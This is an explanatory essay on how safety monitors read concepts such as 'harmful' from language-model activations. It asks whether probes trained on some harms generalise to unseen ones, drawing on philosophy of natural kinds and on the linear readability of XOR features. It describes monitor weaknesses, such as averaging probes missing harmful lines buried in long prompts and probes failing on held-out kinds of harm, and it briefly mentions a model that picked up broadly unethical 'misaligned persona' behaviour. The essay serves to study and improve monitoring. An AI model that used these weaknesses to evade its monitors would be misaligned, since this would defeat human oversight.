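# Whether composite concepts learned by neural networks are real categories, and what this means for safety monitors

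## How monitors read concepts from a network's activations

A safety monitor watches an artificial intelligence (AI) model as it runs and raises an alarm when it detects a chosen concept, such as a request for help with fraud. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Some monitors read the text that passes between the user and the model, while others read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. An alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard, such as blocking the answer, or bring in a human reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both as ways monitoring prevents harm.

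A concept here is a group of inputs or situations that share a label, such as "threat", "written in French" or "harmful". Many of the concepts that safety teams care about are composite, meaning that people define them by combining other concepts. "Harmful" covers fraud, weapons, self-harm and much else, and these may have only the label in common. If they also share something a monitor can detect, then a monitor trained on some of them has a fair chance of recognizing the rest. Otherwise, each one probably needs its own training data.

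### Why developers monitor activations

Monitoring a language model's text well usually requires a second model to read everything the first one reads and writes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from activations, avoids most of that expense because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones did about as well as Gemini 2.5 models prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The company has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

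Probes can also be more accurate than text monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful stretches in recorded agent sessions, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Some of that lead may come from the probe's training on over a million labelled stretches, rather than from its use of activations.

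A newer reason is that text may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning has less evidence in such cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes serve as the first filter, followed by a reviewing model and then by investigating agents and human responders.

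### Points, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such lists are opaque to human readers. Geometry is the usual way to make sense of them. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. Several thousand locate a point in a space nobody can picture, but distances, angles and straight lines work there as they do on paper.

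A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, often along one direction in this space. If "written in French" has a direction, French text lies further along it than English text, largely regardless of topic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence for this picture, called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions together, and the distance along each direction gives the strength of the concept. The review distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all do. There are counterexamples to the strong version in some models, but the weak version has considerable support, much of it from the success of linear probes.

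A linear probe is a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Write x for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number, the bias:

score = w·x + b

The dot means that each number in x is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the weights are (2, −1), and the bias is −3. The activation (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the activation (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the first but not the second. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions, so a single linear probe always divides the space into two regions.

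The weights come from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method: collect examples with and without the concept, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression, a statistical method that adjusts w and b to separate the two groups as well as possible. The resulting probe captures a correlation. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, it can succeed even where the network makes no use of the concept, and with thousands of numbers to choose from, it can easily pick up a pattern peculiar to the training set.

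Because each token has its own activation, a monitor's designers also have to choose how to combine many scores into one, and the choice can matter more than it appears to. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attacks buried in very long prompts. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a few harmful lines barely change the overall average. A more elaborate probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result missed 3%.

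### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. In the version that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses most closely, an encoder gives each unit a score of the same form as a probe's, w·x + b. The unit outputs this score if it is positive and zero otherwise. A decoder then reconstructs the activation by adding up the active units' directions, each multiplied by the unit's output. Training penalises the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. It also penalises the units' total output, which keeps most of them at zero on any given input. Researchers then look at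 the inputs that activate a unit and try to say what they have in common. In 2025 OpenAI used this method on GPT-4o and found a set of "misaligned persona" features, which became more active in versions of the model that had picked up broadly unethical behaviour from training on wrong answers in a narrow area.

Whether an SAE's dictionary has a unit for "harmful" depends on what the SAE was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. So a missing unit is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Labels still seem to help with plain detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons, the network's own computing units, without labels, and found that these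 usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor compares its score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Alfano and colleagues do this at every token, so the alarm can go off halfway through a request. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also disturbs more harmless users. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm.

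When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 93% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million requests, it catches 93 of the 100 attacks and raises about 50,000 false alarms. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The false positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the test includes. Their main probe fired on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The team also tried using two thresholds, with a language model deciding the requests that fell between them. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash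 produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and a detector that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average above 0.91 for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously hurt the user. Given one such conversation and one ordinary one, a probe at that level scores the first higher about 91% of the time.

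A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, since the scores may be in the right order while the threshold is wrong. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when the researchers moved them from a base model to later models derived from it. But a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

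### Combining concepts by and, or and not

Logic has a few ways to combine concepts so that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. Let A and B be two statements about a request, each either true or false.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | A exclusive-or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
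| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | false |

In logic, "or" is true when at least one part is true, while exclusive or (XOR) is true only when exactly one part is. For example, an office that follows up on payments with just one of two required signatures is applying XOR.

A disjunctive concept applies when at least one of its parts, called disjuncts, applies. "Harmful request" is disjunctive because a request counts as harmful if it concerns fraud, weapons, self-harm, or any of the many other harms listed in a policy. Engineers sometimes build the "or" into the detector. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trains a probe for each kind of harm and takes the highest score, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) counts a token as harmful if any of up to 16 probes fires.

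A conjunctive concept applies only when all its parts do, and each part is a conjunct. Phishing is a fair example. It needs the creation of content, say an email, and it needs a request for personal data. A birthday invitation has the first without the second. A customer who asks which personal details a bank will want has the second without the first, or near enough. (A stricter definition would add deception as a further conjunct, because a genuine email from a payroll office can ask for bank details too.)

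Actual policies mix the two forms. Alfano and colleagues, for example, treat a computer-security objective as harmful if it involves an inherently malicious technique, such as credential theft, or if it applies a dual-use technique, such as network scanning, for a malicious purpose.

### A kind of harm the probe never saw

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe to distinguish requests labeled "harmful" from harmless ones, and the harmful examples all involve fraud or weapons. The developer then applies the probe to a request that encourages self-harm, a category absent from the training data. The probe should fire if the network represents harmfulness as a single concept, but there is no particular reason to expect this if "harmful" is only a label for a list of separate categories.

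Two invented networks illustrate the difference. Each has four numbers per activation, and the first three stand for fraud, weapons and self-harm. In the "list" network, the fourth number is always zero. In the "shared" network, it is 1 for every harmful request. Suppose training picks the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the harmful and harmless examples. The weights are then (6, 6, 0, 0) for the list network and (2, 2, 0, 4) for the shared network, with a bias of −3 for both.

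| Request | Activation, list network | Score | Activation, shared network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −3 |
| Fraud | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Weapons | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Self-harm, never seen | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |

Both probes classify every training example correctly. They differ only on self-harm, which the first probe scores the same as a harmless request. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder unit may separate all the available examples and still cover large regions that contain none, so clean separation reveals little about concepts absent from those examples. Even in the shared network, self-harm scores lower than the familiar harms, so a developer who raised the threshold to 2 to reduce false alarms would miss it.

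Whether real networks are more like the first or the second is an empirical question, separate from the philosophical question of whether harm is a natural kind, a single category in the world. Tests on unfamiliar data provide some evidence about networks, but it is hard to interpret. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were right more than 98% of the time on data like their training data, but that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere. That seems to count against a shared feature and to conflict with the AUROC above 0.91 for high-stakes conversations, also on unfamiliar data. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. A new dataset also tends to differ from the old one in wording, length and source as well as in the kinds of harm it contains, so a probe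 may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the concept. A probe may also succeed only because the new requests share phrasing with the old ones. Testing the fraud-and-weapons case requires a narrower experiment that keeps the style of the requests fixed and withholds one kind of harm at a time from training.

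## What makes a category real and not just a list

Philosophers of science have long asked when a lesson learned from some members of a group carries over to the rest. Much of the discussion concerns natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a standard example, while a group made up of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. "Cars manufactured in Germany" falls somewhere between them, and "harmful request" seems to as well, since neither category is arbitrary but both reflect what people care about.

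A category can depend on human interests and still support predictions. For example, someone who has repaired three German cars may have learned something about a fourth. Philosophers call this property projectibility, and it is the one that matters most for monitoring. A category is projectible when people can reasonably expect what they have learned from some of its members to hold for the others.

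### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the best-known demonstration that past cases alone cannot settle what to expect of the next one. Goodman invented the predicate "grue". With a cut-off at the start of 2030, an object is grue if it is green and first observed before then, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

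Nobody expects that emerald to be blue, but it is hard to say why. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition contains a date and an "or", since which words need such definitions depends on the vocabulary one starts with. An object is "bleen" if someone observes it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if someone observes it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was that "green", unlike "grue", is entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many past predictions. This is a sensible practical rule, but it doesn't explain why predictions that use "green" have worked for so long.

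A probe trained on fraud and weapons has the same problem as the miner. "Harmful" and "fraud or weapons" pick out the same training examples, and they differ only on other harmful requests, such as one about self-harm.

### Fodor's premise about disjunctions

Grue is an artificial case. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, found a similar structure in ordinary science. The paper's target is the idea that every science should eventually reduce to physics, and its main example is Gresham's law in economics, often put as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Fodor argued roughly as follows:

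1. Economics reduces to physics only if a law pairs each kind in economics with a kind in physics.
2. A physical description that covers every monetary exchange would have to be a long disjunction of very different things.
3. A disjunction of very different physical kinds is not itself a physical kind.
4. So economics does not reduce to physics.

Fodor supported premise 3, the important one here, with an example. Two laws are that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is sunlight on green plants or friction, there is carbohydrate production or heat. That statement is true, but Fodor doubted that anyone would call it a law, or would call "carbohydrate production or heat" a natural kind.

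The example is persuasive, but it is a weak argument. Fodor took the kinds of a science to be the categories that appear in its laws, and also held that a true generalization is a law only if its categories are kinds. He acknowledged that this is circular. He also considered monetary exchange a real kind in economics, where Gresham's law applies to it, and a list of different cases only when described in the vocabulary of physics. On this view, whether something is one category depends on which generalizations it is supposed to support.

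### Two minerals called jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, tried to explain what is wrong with such disjunctions, and then used the explanation to argue against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green. "Jade is green" would then seem extremely well supported. Now suppose the records show that every piece was jadeite. Each piece still counts as a positive instance, since it was jade and it was green, but the records contain no evidence about nephrite. Kim concluded that "jade is green" is two laws joined together, one well supported and the other untested.

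Suppose a geologist who hasn't yet looked at any samples gives jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, each a 50% chance of always being green, and thinks their colours are unrelated. The chance that all jade is green is then 25%. After a million green pieces of jadeite, the geologist is practically certain that jadeite is always green, and the chance that all jade is green has risen to 50%. The samples support the generalization in a sense, but only by ruling out one of the ways it could fail. The chance for nephrite is still 50%. If the geologist had initially thought that the two minerals probably match, with a 40% chance that both are always green, 40% that neither is, and 10% for each mismatch, the same samples would have raised the chance for nephrite to 80%. A category is projectible to the extent that its members' properties are linked in this way.

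Kim also pointed out that careless use of "or" would make claims far too easy to confirm. Every green emerald is also a green member of the category "emerald or ruby". If green emeralds therefore confirmed that everything in that category is green, they would also confirm that all rubies are green, because the first claim implies the second.

One objection is that any category can be split this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but that doesn't weaken the claim that all emeralds are green. Kim agreed that the word "or" is harmless in itself. "African or non-African emerald" is a clumsy name for a single kind. A problem arises only when the things joined by "or" are so different that members of the category lack the similarity people expect within a kind.

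This reply depends heavily on the word "heterogeneous". In a footnote, Kim suggests defining two kinds as heterogeneous if their disjunction is not a kind, which brings back Fodor's circularity problem. Chemistry supports the reply better. Many properties of a mineral depend on its microstructure, so a difference in microstructure is a reason not to expect the same properties, while a difference in continent of origin mostly is not. People need background knowledge like this, beyond the list itself, to judge whether the list is a kind.

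### Pain, money and computer variables

Kim's real interest was the mind. Many philosophers held, and still hold, that very different physical states can realize the same mental state. Pain might be one state of the nervous system in humans, another in reptiles, and something else again in Martians. Fodor and others inferred that psychology is a science in its own right, with its own kinds. Kim asked why pain should fare any better than jade, since its realizations are supposed to be even more varied, and offered a direct argument:

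1. Science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, that is, by what they can bring about.
2. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it.
3. The physical states that realize pain in different species have different causal powers.
4. So pains in different species belong to different kinds, and pain in general is not a scientific kind.

Kim's view still allows talk of pain to be meaningful. People share a concept of jade because they share criteria for applying the word, even if no single property in nature corresponds to it. The same may be true of "pain". On this view, science should study human pain and reptilian pain separately, just as a theory of jade would consist of a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite. A developer who took this view of "harmful" would train a separate detector for each kind of harm.

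McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), accepts that jade may not be a kind but finds an error in Kim's step from the third premise to the conclusion. Physically different pains do belong to different kinds under a classification that takes account of all their causal powers. But Kim's conclusion requires them to belong to different kinds under every scientific classification, which is false. Astronomers, for example, group orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, regardless of what the bodies are made of, and this grouping works well for predicting orbits.

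McClamrock's other example is a variable in a computer program. While the program runs, the variable can move between memory addresses, sit in fast memory or on disk, and change between compressed and uncompressed form. Its physical forms probably share nothing that distinguishes them from other variables. They count as one variable because of the role they play in the program. Temperature is a similar case within physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that temperature is one form of molecular motion in a gas, a different one in a solid, and something else in a plasma, and that even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet the laws of heat cover all of these cases.

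McClamrock seems right that physical variety does not by itself prevent a category from being a kind. But his reply does not show that any particular category is one, so part of Kim's challenge remains. Suppose that pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Kim asked why anyone should expect the same of Martians, whose brains work differently. There has to be some reason for the similarity. Different forms of money work alike because traders care about what a payment will buy and hardly at all about what it is made of. Anyone who defends "harmful" as a single category needs a reason of the same sort.

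Lenny Clapp argued in *Disjunctive Properties* (2001) that a disjunctive property can be genuine if its disjuncts have causal powers in common. For example, a banknote and a bank transfer are both payments because they share powers such as settling a debt, even though only the banknote can burn. *The Subset View of Realization*, a later criticism of this approach, lists Shoemaker and Wilson as other defenders. But overlap is easy to find. Jadeite and nephrite can both scratch glass, and Fodor observed that any two things, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties. The shared powers would therefore have to be numerous or important enough for the purpose at hand, which makes the difference between a kind and a list one of degree.

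### Clusters and degrees

Thinking about biological species led philosophers in the same direction. Tigers have a lot in common, but no single trait seems to belong to all tigers and only tigers. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and pressure from the environment. A three-legged albino tiger lacks some of the usual properties but is still a tiger. Boyd's account also explains why a species is projectible. If the same mechanisms are at work in unobserved tigers, those tigers will probably have most of the cluster too.

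On this view, a list of harms would be more than a list if one cause tended to produce them together or gave them the same further characteristics. But requiring a mechanism may be too much. Slater (2014) notes in *Natural Kindness* that every up quark has the same charge and spin, and that these properties may go together because of a basic law, without any mechanism. Slater therefore requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, whatever the cause. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, retells Slater's example of three friends, Peg, Ralph and Quinn, who like to spend time together. Someone who sees one of them at the mall can expect to find the others, without needing a theory of friendship.

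Valero drops the cluster too. Building on earlier work by Sören Häggqvist, Valero proposes that a category's naturalness is simply its projectibility, which comes in degrees. "Tiger" ranks high because an animal's being a tiger supports predictions about its diet, speed, anatomy and ancestry. "Heavier than my head" supports a few predictions, and "discovered on a Tuesday" supports almost none. Jade is somewhere in the middle. Valero quotes P. D. Magnus's observation that both jade minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are fairly hard, and therefore inedible and suitable for stone tools. A toolmaker who had worked only with jadeite could therefore reasonably buy nephrite, but a chemist who had analysed only jadeite would have learned almost nothing about nephrite's chemistry.

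The proposal does not solve Goodman's puzzle, because it assumes projectibility without explaining why "green" has it and "grue" lacks it. It also makes naturalness depend on which predictions one counts and how much each matters. This dependence seems more of a help than a drawback for monitoring, because a safety team needs to know how far a particular lesson, such as where to set a probe's threshold, carries over from the harms it has studied to those it has not. The team rarely needs to know whether "harmful" is a natural kind in an absolute sense.

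### Round and green things

All of these arguments are about concepts formed with "or". Concepts formed with "and" seem safer, and Kim mentions the usual reason, that things with a conjunctive property are bound to be similar, while things with a disjunctive one need not be. For example, limes, peas and some marbles are all "round and green", so they resemble one another in both shape and color.

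Defining a category as "round and green" guarantees only that its members share those two properties. A round green thing will probably roll, but so will a round red thing. It will also look dark under red light, but so will a square green thing. Each prediction follows from roundness alone or greenness alone, so the combination adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Stuart Mill made a similar point in the nineteenth century, holding that white things share a natural property but do not form a natural kind. The same entry notes that some philosophers think that if two kinds overlap, one must contain the other, as the cat family contains tigers. By this criterion, round things and green things cannot both be kinds, because peas are both round and green, but some round things are not green and some green things are not round.

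A conjunction also guarantees similarity only where each conjunct already does. "Neither fraud nor weapons" is a conjunction, but it applies to anything that is not fraud and not weapons, including birthday invitations, questions about tax, and self-harm. Kim himself warned that properties are not inherently conjunctive or disjunctive, and that a disjunctive predicate can express any property.

Some conjunctions support predictions that neither part supports alone. Valero illustrates what Manolo Martínez calls synergic kinds by changing the example of the three friends, so that Peg, Ralph and Quinn are now in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them at the mall is no guide to where the others are, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third is absent. Martínez finds the same pattern in genetics, where one gene can change the effect of another. Phishing may be another case, since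 a request to write an email that asks strangers for their bank details raises a suspicion that neither part would raise alone. So a conjunction should count as a category of its own, not just an overlap, when its members share something beyond what the parts predict separately.

### Convex regions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric criterion for separating natural properties from the rest. It applies to spaces in which similar things lie close together, such as the space of colours, whose dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation. Under this criterion, a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning a region that contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades are both green, then any shade between them should be green too.

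The convexity criterion handles many of the earlier examples well. "Red or green" fails because yellow and orange lie between red and green. "Grue" fails once the space has a second dimension for the date of first observation. Halfway between a green object first seen in 2028 and a blue one first seen in 2032 is a blue-green object first seen in 2030, which is not grue. The criterion also favours "and" over "or", because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex but their union usually is not. "Round and green" therefore passes even though it supports no new predictions, so convexity is not sufficient for projectibility.

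Convexity may not be necessary either. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (Lucas Bechberger and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger, 2017) uses the concept "child" to show what goes wrong when dimensions are correlated. Children get taller as they get older, so they form a slanted band on a chart of age and height. Researchers often measure dissimilarity across separate dimensions like these by adding up the differences on each. By this measure, a point lies between two others if going through it doesn't increase the total distance. A two-year-old of 85 cm and a twelve-year-old of 150 cm differ by 10 years and 65 cm. A route through "two years old and 150 cm tall" covers the 65 cm first and then the 10 years, for the same total, so that point lies between the two children. A convex region containing both children would therefore have to contain a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall.

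Measuring along straight lines avoids this result, because a straight slanted band is then convex. But many correlations are curved. An average newborn is about 50 cm long, and an average twelve-year-old is about 150 cm tall. The midpoint between them is a six-year-old who is 100 cm tall, about 15 cm below the average for that age. The concept "child of average height" is therefore not convex on this measure, though pediatricians find it useful. Bechberger and Kühnberger recommend a weaker condition, which requires only that a concept have a central part from which one can reach every member without leaving the region.

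Whether a concept is convex also depends on the choice of space. Jadeite and nephrite are neighbours in a space of look and feel, and may well form a single convex region there, but they form two separate regions in a space of chemical composition. Someone could even construct a space in which Goodman's "grue" is convex. Each layer of a neural network at least provides a definite space in which researchers can measure how convex a concept is, though distances in that space may not follow similarities in the world.

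### Three tests

The arguments about jade and pain mix questions that have separate answers when a monitor has to detect the category. These questions can be treated as three tests, one for the world, one for the model and one for the monitor.

A category is real in the world if its members share properties beyond those that put them in the category. Hardness, for example, is weak evidence that jade is a real category if people already use hardness to decide what to call jade. For "harmful request", the further properties might be that the same sort of person makes the different requests, or that the same response suits them all. A refusal may be the right response to someone who wants to build a weapon, but someone who is thinking about self-harm needs support, so the two requests do not behave as one kind in at least that respect.

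A category is real for the model if the network uses one internal variable for all its members. Researchers can look for a direction in activation space that is active for every member, then test it by steering, which means adding that direction to the activations to see how the network's behaviour changes. If the network uses the same direction to refuse fraud, weapons and self-harm, it treats them as one category when refusing, whether or not they form one in the world. Failure to find such a direction is weaker evidence that the network lacks the category. McClamrock points out that a single variable in a computer program can take different physical forms at different moments, and a network might likewise encode one concept differently from layer to layer.

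The test for the monitor is whether a detector trained on some kinds of members also catches a kind left out of training. This deliberately recreates Kim's thought experiment, with jadeite in the training set and nephrite held out. The detector must also not flag harmless cases that resemble the held-out members, since a detector that flags everything would catch every held-out member too.

Jade shows how the results of these tests can differ. Suppose an online marketplace trains a probe on a language model's activations to find advertisements for jade, using only advertisements for jadeite. Sellers mostly write "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, so the model may well have learned a single variable for it, and the probe would then catch advertisements for nephrite too. In this case jade passes the tests for the model and the monitor, although chemically it fails the test for the world.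 Now suppose a customs laboratory trains a detector on the chemical composition of jadeite samples. It will probably miss nephrite, because nothing in the measurements connects the two minerals. The marketplace can manage with one detector, but the laboratory needs either a second detector or nephrite samples to add to the first one's training data.

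## Which combinations a simple detector can pick out

The jade probe in the marketplace example works because the language model has one variable for both minerals. But a probe can also work for a combination that has no variable of its own in the network, because when individual features are readable, some combinations of them are automatically readable too. A working probe is therefore weak evidence that its target is a real category, either in the world or for the model.

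### And, or and exclusive or

Suppose a network stores two features, a and b, along separate directions. Feature a is 1 if a text is in French and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the text mentions a cat and 0 if not. A linear probe can add them with equal weights of 1. The sum is 2 for French texts that mention a cat, 1 for texts with exactly one of the two features, and 0 for the rest. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe detects texts with both features ("and"), and with a threshold of 0.5, it detects texts with at least one ("or").

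A probe for exclusive or (XOR) would have to answer yes when the sum is 1 and no when it is 0 or 2, which is impossible with one threshold. Changing the weights doesn't help. Let the score be w₁a + w₂b + c. The two cases with exactly one feature score w₁ + c and w₂ + c, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The other two cases score c and w₁ + w₂ + c, which add up to the same total. A probe for XOR would need positive scores for the first pair and negative scores for the second, but then the totals would differ. A linear probe therefore gets at most three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%, which a probe for "or" already reaches, since it is wrong only when both features are present.

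All this assumes that a feature is either fully present or fully absent. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal chance, and counts as present above 0.5, then a simple detector can't pick out even "and" perfectly. The best diagonal line gets about 92% of cases right.

A linear probe can detect some combinations that aren't real categories and miss some that are. A probe for "in French or about a cat" could be nearly perfect, but someone who has studied French texts has learned nothing about English texts on cats. Payments with exactly one of two required signatures are arguably a real category in an office, because they are all on hold and all need a call to whoever hasn't signed. But no linear probe can detect that category from the two signature features alone.

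### A third direction

The obstacle disappears if the network also stores "a and b" as a separate number. The network can compute this number as ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

| a | b | and = ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2 × and |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR, which a linear probe can compute with weights of 1, 1 and −2. With only the first two numbers, the four cases are the corners of a flat square. The third number lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four cases. A linear probe can compute 14 of them on the flat square, all except XOR and its opposite, and all 16 once the corner is lifted.

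The third number can be anything in the activation that depends on the two features jointly and isn't just the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it lifts a corner in the same way an exact "and" does.

A more complex probe can compute the interaction between features itself. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if a family of probes has limited complexity and remains usable after any change of coordinates that keeps straight lines straight, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes. Degree 2 adds products such as ab, which equals "a and b" when both features are 0 or 1. In experiments on Pythia, a family of small open language models, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20 percentage points of AUROC on a task about agreement between tokens. Agreement between two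 yes-or-no features is the opposite of XOR, so a linear probe should struggle on this kind of task.

### Meaningless combinations in a language model

In January 2024, Sam Marks set out to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that language models often make XORs readable even when they have no obvious use for them. The experiments, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), supported Shah. Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, and true and false statements about where cities are, taken from his earlier paper *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each had a negated version, such as "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Marks recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop and trained linear probes for the speaker, for the word "not",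 for truth, and for XORs of these.

The probes classified test statements by their XORs almost perfectly. High accuracy on the training statements would have meant little, because there were only about 2,400 of them and each activation had 5,120 numbers. One of the XORs was "Alice XOR not", which applies to Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones and has no evident use in predicting text. The result held when the name came at the end, and also for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

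Marks also shuffled the model's weights, which erased what it had learned but kept many of its statistical properties. Probes could still detect the speaker and the word "not", since each word still produced its own activations, but their accuracy on "Alice XOR not" no longer exceeded 75%. The XOR directions therefore depended on training. In a second check, Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" showed up in the first direction and the speaker in the third, but their XOR showed up only from about the sixth, so it accounted for less of the variation.

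The effect is not universal, though. One researcher tried a similar experiment with product reviews on a different model and reported over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on the XOR, calling the result preliminary. In the discussion of Marks's post, another group reported that XOR accuracy in the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only at its last layer and at one fairly early point in training. Lee and Kondor found that XOR needed a degree-2 probe in two slightly larger Pythia models, while "and"-type tasks needed only a linear one. However, their probes took only the scores of basic probes as input, so they could not have detected an "and" that the network stored elsewhere.

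### Why a network would make them readable

Shah offered two kinds of explanation and expected both to be partly right. One is that XORs may be useful. A statement that a city is in a certain country is true if the city and country match, and the negated statement is true if they don't, so the truth of these statements is an XOR of "match" and "not". A model that often handles negation might learn to combine "not" with many other features. Marks found this plausible for "not", but not for a word like "banana".

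The other possibility is that XORs are a by-product. The network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, perhaps because the two compete for the same components. If the difference is systematic, it is an interaction, and a probe can use it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) provides evidence for such interactions, though it doesn't test XOR. It splits a word's activation into a part for the word, a part for its class (such as its part of speech), and a part for that pairing. The pairing part appeared in all six language models tested, and a classifier could recover the word's class from it alone. It also appeared in a model trained on an artificial language in which word and class contributed separately, so some of it must come from the network's architecture rather than language.

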